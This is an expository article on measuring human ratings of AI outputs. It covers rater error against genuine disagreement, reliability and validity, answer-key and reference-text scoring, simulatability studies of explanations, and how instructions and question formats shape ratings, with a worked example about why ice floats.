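# Measuring how well people judge AI outputs: rater calibration, error and genuine disagreement

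## Ratings of AI outputs as measurements

Human ratings of AI outputs are the scores, labels and choices that people give to the text, images or files an AI system produces. A rater may score an answer from 1 to 5, pick the better of two answers, or mark whether a report meets a written criterion. Some of what raters judge has a checkable answer, such as whether a sum is right, but much of it does not, such as how well an answer explains something, whether its tone suits the reader, or how good the writing is. Developers use both kinds of rating to train models, to rank them, and to check automatic judges, which are AI models that rate outputs in place of people. All three uses depend on how well the ratings measure the quality in question, called the *target property*.

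### Who rates, and for what

The best-known use of ratings in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several people ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings. Third, they train another model, the reward model, to score any possible output in line with those rankings. Fourth, they use its scores to adjust the original model. From the third step on, the reward model's scores take the place of the raters' rankings, so they can reflect the raters' mistakes as well as their judgment.

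Many of these raters come from crowdsourcing sites, which offer small paid tasks to large numbers of people. Others are subject experts whom data companies hire for short projects. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on this work, follows a former journalist through two such jobs at the data company Mercor. In one, workers wrote ideal answers to sample questions and listed what made those answers ideal. In the other, she rated chatbot conversations for how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Outsiders seldom learn who rated what. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on variation between raters, cites an analysis showing that major developers virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

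Members of the public also rate models on the website Arena, where they compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, turns the votes into a ranking. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. In *$100M in eight months*, the site's chief executive, Angelopoulos, puts the total at more than 82 million votes. Expert comparisons take much longer. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took them over an hour on average.

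That cost is a large part of the appeal of automatic judges, which developers check against human ratings. The *GDPval* judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of professional work from Google DeepMind, reports corresponding figures of 96.2% and 99.8%. The *GDPval* experts compared whole pieces of work and chose the better one, while the *MKA* experts passed or failed one narrow criterion at a time, each stating the expected value or property. The tasks and raters also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but near-perfect agreement is much easier to reach when someone has already decided what the raters should look for.

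Checking an LLM judge against human ratings can mislead when nobody has decided which rating is correct. The usual procedure is to combine several human ratings of each output into one "gold label" and pick the judge that matches these labels most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested this procedure on ratings of toxic language. The judge selected this way performed 34% worse than the one they selected with a method that allows more than one reasonable rating.

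### Two explanations of why ice floats

Suppose a model answers "Why does ice float?" twice, and raters score the quality of each explanation from 1 to 5.

> Explanation A: Water expands as it freezes. Ice is therefore less dense than liquid water, so it floats.

> Explanation B: Marbles poured into a jar settle close together, but the same marbles glued into an open honeycomb need a bigger jar. Water molecules do much the same when they freeze, locking into a six-sided lattice full of gaps. Air fills the gaps and lifts the ice, as it lifts a rubber ring. A litre of ice weighs about 80 grams less than a litre of water, which is why an iceberg floats with its tip above the waves.

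The sentence about air is false. The gaps in the lattice are empty, and ice with no air in it floats too.

Ines reads B quickly, likes the marbles and gives it a 5. When a colleague points to the sentence about air, she lowers her score to 3. Jonas and Ruth both noticed that sentence on first reading. Jonas gives A a 5 and B a 2, because A tells the reader what matters in two sentences. Ruth gives A a 3 and B a 4. She takes a point off B for the sentence about air, but she thinks a reader will remember the marbles long after forgetting the word "dense". After hearing each other's reasons, neither changes a score.

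Ines made an *evaluator error*, which is a rating that the rater would withdraw on careful review or that is wrong by a standard everyone concerned accepts. Jonas and Ruth have a *genuine disagreement*, in which careful raters stand by different ratings because they understand or weigh the target property differently. The definition of error includes the accepted standard because careful review doesn't correct every wrong rating. A rater who firmly believes that trapped air keeps ice afloat would defend a 5 for B however many times they reread it, and would still be wrong about the physics.

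Researchers define rater error in slightly different ways. Guerdan and colleagues count as error any difference between a rater's answer and what the same rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset whose raters came back after two months and judged the pooled labels and reasons blind. In one of its two analyses, a label is an error if the rater who gave it later rejected it. Xu and colleagues define error by its cause, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a fault in the interface. These definitions can conflict. If a rater misreads the instructions the same way both times, the label is an error by Xu and colleagues' definition but not by the self-review, because the rater doesn't reject it.

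Disagreements like the one between Jonas and Ruth seem to be common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets used to train models and found that raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, and mistakes or fabrications in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough, because Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes themselves and agreed only moderately with one another. They also note that raters may overlook a mistake in an answer, or may see it and differ over how much it matters, so a mistake in an answer does not imply a mistake by a rater.

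Some ratings fit neither description, because a rater with no view about B still has to enter a number. In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call answers given without an opinion "non-attitudes", a term from survey research. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but inconsistency is only indirect evidence that a rater had no opinion, since the rater may have had a weak one or been tired.

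### True value and error

The simplest model of a rating comes from psychology and survey research:

observed rating = true value + error

In a school test the true value belongs to the pupil. Chew and colleagues attach it to the thing under judgment, and write

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

where Y is the rating that rater i gives output j on occasion t, μ is the output's true value, and ε is everything that pushes the rating away from it, such as a missed sentence, tiredness or a habit of harsh scoring. If the true value of B is 3, Ines's 5 contains an error of +2, Ruth's 4 an error of +1 and Jonas's 2 an error of −1. Averaging over many raters cancels errors that point in opposite directions. It does nothing about errors that all the raters share.

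This model makes Ruth and Jonas wrong by construction, because it has nowhere else to put the difference between them. Chew and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which each rater may have a true value of their own:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term δ is the stable difference between how rater i sees output j and how raters in general see it. They developed the model for labels of all kinds; on a 1-to-5 scale one can simply add the parts up. For explanation B:

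| Rater | Shared value | Rater's own difference | Error | Observed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3 | 0 | +2 | 5 |
| Jonas | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ruth | 3 | +1 | 0 | 4 |

In practice, only the last column is visible. Ruth's 4 could equally reflect a difference of +1 and no error, or no difference and an error of +1. Telling these apart requires more than that single number, such as a second rating by Ruth, her reasons, or her reaction to Jonas's.

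The appropriate version also depends on the raters' role, which is not a statistical question. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold *authority*, as representatives of a population that has some right to decide how the system behaves. If a company wants short answers and hires Ruth to apply that policy, it can treat her 4 as a mistake. If it hired her as one of a sample of readers, her 4 is part of what it set out to learn, and averaging it away loses information.

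### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far ratings would repeat with other raters or on another occasion. Classical test theory, the body of work behind the first equation, defines it as a share of variance:

reliability = variance of true values ÷ variance of observed ratings

If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the variance of the observed ratings is the sum of the true-value variance and the error variance. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from the true values, so it depends on the outputs as well as the raters. With a true-value variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, reliability is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. If the same raters judge outputs that are more similar in quality, so that the true-value variance falls to 0.25 while the error variance stays the same, reliability drops to 0.5.

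Reliability also depends on what is supposed to repeat. Jonas and Ruth would probably each give the same scores again next week, so each is reliable over time. But replacing Jonas with Ruth reverses the order of A and B.

*Validity* is how far ratings measure the target property and not something else. It is easiest to see where the right answer is known, so suppose for a moment that raters score correctness alone, and that the instructions fix a 5 for an explanation with no false statement and a 3 for one with a single false statement. A should get 5 and B should get 3. Three groups of three raters return these scores:

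| Group | Ratings of A | Ratings of B | Reliable? | Valid for correctness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| South | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | Yes | No |
| East | 5, 2, 4 | 1, 5, 3 | No | Poorly |

The South raters all missed the sentence about air and scored how lively the writing was. They agreed with each other as perfectly as the North raters did, so no measure of agreement could reveal their mistake. The East raters' averages put A ahead of B by 3.7 to 3, but without the first rater, B would lead by 4 to 3.

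*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites findings that crowdworkers flag fewer errors in assertively worded outputs, and that human judges shift towards answers with fake references or rich formatting whether or not the answers are correct. It also warns that researchers tend to take reliability as proof of validity, partly because reliability is much easier to measure. Even one rater's misreading can produce ratings that are reliable but not valid. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater's scores will be very consistent, but they will measure a different property from the one the designers had in mind.

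Someone can find the South group's errors in judging correctness by looking up the physics. But *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI evaluation as social science measurement, points out that explanation quality has no directly observable and universally agreed scores to compare with. The evidence for validity therefore has to be indirect, such as a test of whether people who read the higher-rated explanation are better at predicting what happens to a full bottle of water in a freezer. A good result would support the ratings without proving them right, since an explanation can also be good in ways this test doesn't measure.

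### Three meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" turns up throughout work on ratings, for three different things.

*Rater calibration* means getting raters to apply the same standard, usually by training them on examples and a rubric (written criteria for the rating). Large educational testing companies do this with the people who score essays. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) contrast those large, experienced pools with the raters of AI outputs, who may be fewer, less well trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters can distort the results more. Training would have helped Ines, who needed to check every sentence. With Jonas and Ruth, the trainer would first have to decide whether brevity or vividness counts for more. Their scores would then match because the instructions had settled the question, and the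 data would no longer show their disagreement.

*Confidence calibration* is the match between how sure a rater is and how often the rater is right. A rater who claims 90% certainty on each of a hundred judgments should be right on about ninety of them. If Ines was certain that B contained nothing false, she was overconfident. Calibration requires a right answer, so it applies to the sentence about air but not clearly to the choice between Ruth's 4 and Jonas's 2.

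*Statistical adjustment*, which some researchers also call calibration, leaves the raters as they are and changes their scores afterwards. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish took 15 raters' scores for news summaries, estimated each rater's severity (a stable tendency to score lower than others) and recalculated the quality of the summaries, which changed the ranking of the models that had written them. This kind of adjustment suits a rater who takes a point off everything, but it would not change Jonas's and Ruth's scores. His 5 and 2 and her 3 and 4 both average 3.5, so neither rater counts as severe.

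## Why explanation quality and style have no answer key

Explanation B has no correct score, so nobody can mark Jonas's 2 or Ruth's 4 as wrong. By contrast, a tester who asks a model at what temperature water freezes, in degrees Celsius at sea level, can write down "0" beforehand and compare it with the model's answer. Researchers have tried to extend this kind of checking to longer and more open-ended answers, but it works less well the further they extend it.

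### Matching an answer key

The strictest method is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one on the tester's list. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for short factual questions. A program converts all the answers to lower case, removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and looks for the model's answer on the list. The model's score is the share of questions with a match.

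An answer key only works for a question with one right answer, or few enough to list. Even then, a right answer can be marked wrong because it is written differently from the key. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, exact match marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key was "entire_limb". Mathematics has the same problem with "1/2" and "0.5". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the programs that check answers during training, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are right. But the checkers recognise only 86% to 93% of the right answers on average, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

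Misses like these can change which model looks best. Kamalloo and colleagues re-marked 12 systems' answers to 301 questions by hand. The score for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that tended to answer in long sentences, rose from 12.6% to 71.4%. A version given 64 example questions beforehand rose from 33.9% to 75.8% and moved from eleventh place to first.

A longer list of accepted answers helps. In *CLEV* (2025), exact match recorded true positives of 62% to 74% on a quiz dataset with several accepted answers per question, and 23% to 34% on a dataset with only one. The second dataset also requires several steps of reasoning, so harder questions probably explain some of the gap. *AusClinBench* turned some of its free-text questions into multiple choice. That solves the matching problem, but when scores rise, it is unclear whether the models already knew the answers or the options made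 the questions easier.

Two members of Kamalloo's team marked the same 1,490 answers by hand and still disagreed on 202 of them, or 13.6%. Most disagreements came from questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list, or had an answer that changes over time, such as the latest series of a television show. Someone has to decide what such a question means before writing an answer key. The meaning of "Why does ice float?" is clear enough, but nobody could list all the good explanations.

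### Comparing with a reference text

When there are too many right answers to list, a tester can write one good answer, called the reference, and count how many words a model's answer shares with it. A common score, F1, combines two fractions:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

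Suppose the reference is the ten-word sentence "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." Explanation A has 16 words, and nine of them match, so its precision is 9/16, its recall is 9/10, and its F1 is 0.69. Explanation B has 65 words after the program drops "a", "an" and "the". Seven of them match, for an F1 of 0.19.

Jonas would be pleased with that result. But suppose someone with Ruth's taste writes the reference instead:

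> When water freezes, its molecules lock into a lattice full of gaps and take up more space, like marbles glued into a honeycomb, which need a bigger jar than loose marbles do. A litre of ice therefore weighs less than a litre of water, so ice floats.

| Text | F1 with the plain reference | F1 with the marble reference |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Explanation B | 0.19 | 0.57 |
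| "Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water." | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The order of A and B now depends on who wrote the reference, so the disagreement between Jonas and Ruth has only moved to an earlier step. A worse problem is that the sentence in the last row is false but easily beats A, because it differs from the plain reference by a single word. Cutting the false sentence about air from B leaves its score with the plain reference at 0.19. F1 also penalises longer, more informative answers because the extra words are less likely to match, as *'Tis but Thy Name* (2022) points out.

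Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found similar trouble with real explanations. They used questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Copying the question repeatedly, or picking the answer to an unrelated question, could score higher than systems built for the task. Their own system scored higher than the human-written reference answers, but people who compared the two preferred the human answers by 68% to 14% for one version of the system and by 72% to 17% for another. Today's models write far better explanations than that system did, but ROUGE-L has the same fault when it is used to score them.

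Automatic judges can handle paraphrase by comparing meanings instead of words. Long, confident answers used to fool them easily. Kamalloo and colleagues collected 47 InstructGPT answers containing material they could not trace to any source. When used as judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 of them and the newer GPT-4 accepted nine. Better judges may bring that number close to zero, but comparing meanings still requires a reference answer, and someone still has to choose whether that reference is the plain explanation or the one that uses marbles.

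### The parts of an explanation

"Good" covers several qualities, and an explanation can have some of them without the others. This makes it hard for a tester to score explanations directly without a reference, because people would first have to agree on what makes an explanation good.

*Correctness* is whether the statements are true. A is correct, but B is wrong about the air. Correctness comes closest to having an answer key, though someone still has to decide when a simplification becomes false.

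*Completeness* is whether anything important is missing. A mentions that water expands as it freezes but gives no reason. B attributes the expansion to the open lattice but doesn't explain why water molecules form it. A reader could ask "why" again after either answer, and a chemistry teacher and a parent would want the explanation to stop at different points.

*Clarity* and *fit to the audience* are hard to separate because how clear a text is depends on who reads it. A is short, but a child may not know the word "dense". In a case from Zhang and colleagues' data, a user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wasn't sure what it meant. One answer brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, another kept to the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics, and the raters disagreed about which was better. The right level depended on how much physics the user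 knew, which the raters could only guess.

*Faithfulness* is whether a model's explanation of its own answer matches how the model actually reached that answer. A bank's model might turn down a loan because of the applicant's postcode but give low income as the reason. That explanation is unfaithful, even if it is clear and the applicant's income really is low. A rater who sees only the text can judge whether the reason is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. Faithfulness doesn't apply to A and B because they are about ice, not the model.

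*Usefulness* is what the reader can do or predict after reading the explanation. Raters can give an opinion on it, but a tester can also measure it, and the opinions may not match the measurements.

### Rated and tested usefulness

Ratings of explanations of a model's behaviour are easy to compare with a test, because the model's actual outputs are the right answers. Readers who understand the model should be able to predict its outputs. Researchers call this *simulatability*, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input.

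Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the counterfactual test, the students made their predictions without explanations, then predicted the same cases again with explanations, so any improvement had to come from the explanations, practice or chance. Hase and Bansal also balanced the items so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer instead of the model's.

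The model classified one review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive, and one explanation method named "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered version began "A teary film", with other words changed as well, and the model classified it as negative. The explanation sounds sensible, but it doesn't tell the reader what the model will output once "bittersweet" is gone. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses predicted the new output correctly.

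The experiment compared five methods using 2,166 predictions, and only two improvements were clear. LIME, which lists the features that pushed the output up or down, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, give or take 8.8. A method that shows the most similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6.

The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" On the income data, LIME had the highest average rating, 5.4, and raised accuracy the most. But a combination of several methods came second, with 5.1, and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, give or take 10.3. Hase and Bansal then checked whether students were more often right after seeing an explanation they had rated highly. Moving from a rating of 4 to a 5 was associated with a change in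 accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income.

Both ranges include zero, so the study found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness. As Hase and Bansal point out, it didn't show that there is no link. The data can't rule out that each step up the rating scale went with five more points of accuracy, which would put the top rating roughly 30 points above the bottom one. Nobody should assume the link without testing it.

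Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured readers' confidence instead of their ratings. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. With the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. In some cases, a persuasive detail led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. A rater asked how helpful an explanation was might well report this added confidence rather than the much smaller gain in accuracy.

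Because human experiments are slow, many researchers now use an AI model in place of the reader. The results depend heavily on the task and on the model doing the predicting. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped predict news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five AI predictors. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested clarity more directly by having a model rewrite the evidence behind an answer as fluent prose, which barely improved predictions.

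AI predictors are also a poor guide to what helps people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations from three models raised a weaker AI predictor's accuracy by an average of about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy by two points. The AI's individual predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

### What readers call good writing

Style also has several parts. A program can easily measure length and format by counting words and headings, but deciding how long an answer should be is much harder. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and Zhang and colleagues list the pair as a disagreement over length. Tone depends on the reader and their mood. Originality depends on what the reader has read before, since Ruth may be seeing the marbles for the first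 time while a physics teacher has seen them every year. The last part is taste, which is simply liking one text better than another.

One way to look for a standard is to ask experts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and three AI models imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Both groups then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They judged which was better written and, in a separate task, which was closer to the original author's style.

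In one condition, the models worked from instructions and sample passages. In the other, the researchers further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on an author's complete works. The table shows preference on writing quality as an odds ratio. A value below 1 means readers preferred the human text, and a value above 1 means they preferred the AI text. The table also shows agreement within each group as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

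| Readers | AI text | Odds ratio, quality | Kappa, quality | Kappa, closeness to author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Prompted | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| General | Prompted | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Expert | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Experts strongly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models, while general readers tended to prefer the AI passages. Both groups preferred the AI passages when the models were fine-tuned. The prompted models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so the study is better evidence about readers than about current AI prose.

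We can't conclude from the kappas alone that the experts were measuring quality and the general readers were guessing. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected general readers to agree less because their tastes are more varied. They also excluded people who rushed, and flagged for possible exclusion those who gave off-topic reasons. The general readers' preference for AI text was also too consistent to be pure chance, but a modest shared preference combined with many careless answers would produce much the same numbers. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats disagreement as inherent to creative work rather than as noise, citing surveys that found low agreement even among experts. Much of the disagreement may well be inherent, but low agreement can't establish that.

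The experts' higher agreement has more than one explanation too. Nearly all of them had trained in similar programmes, so they may have learned to look for the same things. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) studied the reasons that the same 28 writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices, and the two groups used partly different criteria. The lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery, and often picked out the same phrase as a strength or a flaw.

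A lay judge in that study complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. Counting their length against the passage is an evaluator error when judges are asked which passage sounds more like Wallace, because the original text supplies a standard, but it is a matter of taste when they are asked which passage is better written.

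Experts can also doubt their own standards. When the researchers told writers that they had preferred AI passages, one admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about choosing "the easier as opposed to the more unique". The writer may have been withdrawing the rating after careful review, which would make the original rating an error, or may have been reacting to the news that AI wrote the passage rather than to the prose.

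### Why raters prefer opposite answers

Creative writing might be an extreme case. The disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sorted by cause came from more ordinary chatbot requests in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. The ten causes in their full list overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
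| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or fabrications in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is unclear. One chatbot responded by describing itself as a reliable database, while another displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are fair readings of the request, so a rater can prefer one response without thinking the other is badly done.

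Zhang and colleagues' study shows that there was usually something reasonable to disagree about, but it doesn't measure how often raters made mistakes. The paper concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from rater error, because causes such as length, technical level and unclear requests influenced over 75% of them. Xu and colleagues restate this as fewer than 25% being pure annotation error. The figures don't support either claim, because none of the ten causes is a rater error such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. The last row counts mistakes in the answers, not by the raters. A rater can also prefer short answers and still miss a false sentence in one. To learn how often raters made mistakes, someone would have to go back to them.

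The usual training methods hide disagreement among raters. Reward models commonly learn from the majority choice, so a pair that splits five raters three to two gets the same label as a pair on which all five agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5, and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they were sharply divided, and 0.86 where most called a tie. So the model scored divided pairs much more like clear wins than like ties.

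Training on every individual rating didn't solve this as long as the model could output only one number per answer. Zhang and colleagues then built reward models that predict a spread of scores. One of them predicts an average μ and a variance σ² for each answer, so an answer that some raters love and others hate can have a middling μ and a large σ². They measured how well each model could distinguish pairs of answers that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed about, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. On HelpSteer2, the ordinary models scored between 0.48 and 0.49. The model that predicts μ and σ² scored 0.58 and was as good as the best ordinary model at picking the preferred answer. A model that predicts the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65 but was slightly worse at picking the preferred answer. These gains are modest, but they show that ratings contain information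 about disagreement that a single score loses.

Automatic judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of pairs where raters were divided and 73% of pairs where they agreed on a winner. When requests were unclear, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A model trained to ask first would therefore score lower, even though many users might want it to ask.

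### What a rule can check

Parts of explanation quality and style can still go to a rule, provided that someone first decides what the rule is. For A, B and the bank's model, the division looks roughly like this:

| Part | What a rule could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does B contain the claim that air lifts the ice? | How much should one false sentence cost? |
| Completeness | Does the text mention that ice is less dense? | Is the lattice needed as well? |
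| Length | A has 16 words and B has 78 | Are the extra words worth reading? |
| Originality | Does the comparison appear in common textbooks? | Is it new to this reader? |
| Faithfulness | Does the loan decision change if only the postcode changes? | Which of several causes deserves a mention? |

Developers often use a rubric to split a quality into checkable items like these. A model can still make mistakes when it checks them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an analysis of such mistakes. In 36% of them, the model passed an answer that met only part of a requirement, and in 35% it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related claim in place of the required one.

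Perfect checking would still leave the question of how much each part counts. Suppose Jonas and Ruth agree on these scores:

| Part | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 |
| Brevity | 5 | 2 |
| Memorability | 2 | 5 |

Jonas and Ruth both give accuracy a third of the weight. Jonas gives the other two thirds to brevity, so A gets (5 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 5 and B gets (3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2.3. Ruth gives them to memorability, so A gets (5 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 3 and B gets (3 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 4.3. Rounded to whole numbers, these are the scores they gave at the start. They agree on how accurate, brief and memorable each explanation is, but still rank the two in opposite orders. A tester could not work out whose weights to use by learning more about ice.

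## How instructions, scales and rubrics shape ratings

The designer of a rating task can settle the difference between Jonas and Ruth in advance by telling raters that brevity counts for more, or can ask raters to use their own judgment. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls a task *prescriptive* if it gives raters one standard to apply and *descriptive* if it asks for their own views. The choice depends on what the ratings are for. A social media company needs raters to apply its content policy even if they disagree with it, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs raters' own opinions.

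### One standard or each rater's own

If Jonas and Ruth give B different scores under prescriptive instructions, either one of them has misapplied the instructions or the instructions don't cover the case, and both problems can be fixed. Under descriptive instructions, their difference may be what the researcher wants to record, or it may be a slip, and the researcher can't tell which from the scores alone.

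Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets neither give raters a standard to apply nor ask for their personal opinions. Given an instruction such as "Rate the quality of this explanation from 1 to 5", some raters will guess what the developer wants and others will go by their own preferences, so the ratings are not a survey of opinion or a consistent application of one policy.

To show the contrast, one study randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

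| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People in the control group agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. Asking about "criteria" without detailed guidelines therefore made little difference, and the control group probably fell back on personal views. The prescriptive group applied one standard, but its high agreement, like that of the South raters, doesn't show that the standard was good.

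Both approaches take a lot of work to do well. For a prescriptive task, someone has to choose the standard and anticipate the hard cases. Facebook's guidelines for moderators were 300 pages long, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. A descriptive task needs enough raters to represent the people whose views it surveys, which can mean dozens or hundreds per item. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected ratings from 641 people, but on only 15 posts.

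### Scores, choices and yes/no items

The format of the question also affects how much disagreement appears in the data. Here are the answers Jonas and Ruth would give about the two explanations of why ice floats:

| Question | Jonas | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| How good is each, from 1 to 5? | A 5, B 2 | A 3, B 4 |
| Which is better? | A | B |
| Is every statement true? | A yes, B no | A yes, B no |
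| Does it use an everyday comparison? | A no, B yes | A no, B yes |
| Is it under 30 words long? | A yes, B no | A yes, B no |

Scores show how strongly each rater prefers one explanation, as long as the raters use the numbers in the same way. Choosing between A and B doesn't require this, because a rater who scores everything a point lower still prefers the same explanation. But a choice counts Jonas's three-point gap and Ruth's one-point gap as one vote each, and it can't show that a rater thinks both explanations are poor.

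The yes/no items produce perfect agreement because each covers something much narrower than quality. Jonas and Ruth still weigh the items differently, but whoever sets the points now decides the weights. A wins two to one if every "yes" earns one point, but B wins three to two if the everyday comparison earns three points.

Yes/no items can also be vague. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion such as "does not overstate certainty" still leaves the rater to decide what counts as overstating. According to earlier research on educational assessment, raters may then fall back on their overall impression. Jonas and Ruth would disagree again over "Is the explanation engaging?", and their yes/no answers would give less detail than their scores did. Attaching examples to the criterion can help, but raters usually need training to use them consistently.

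### How long the scale should be

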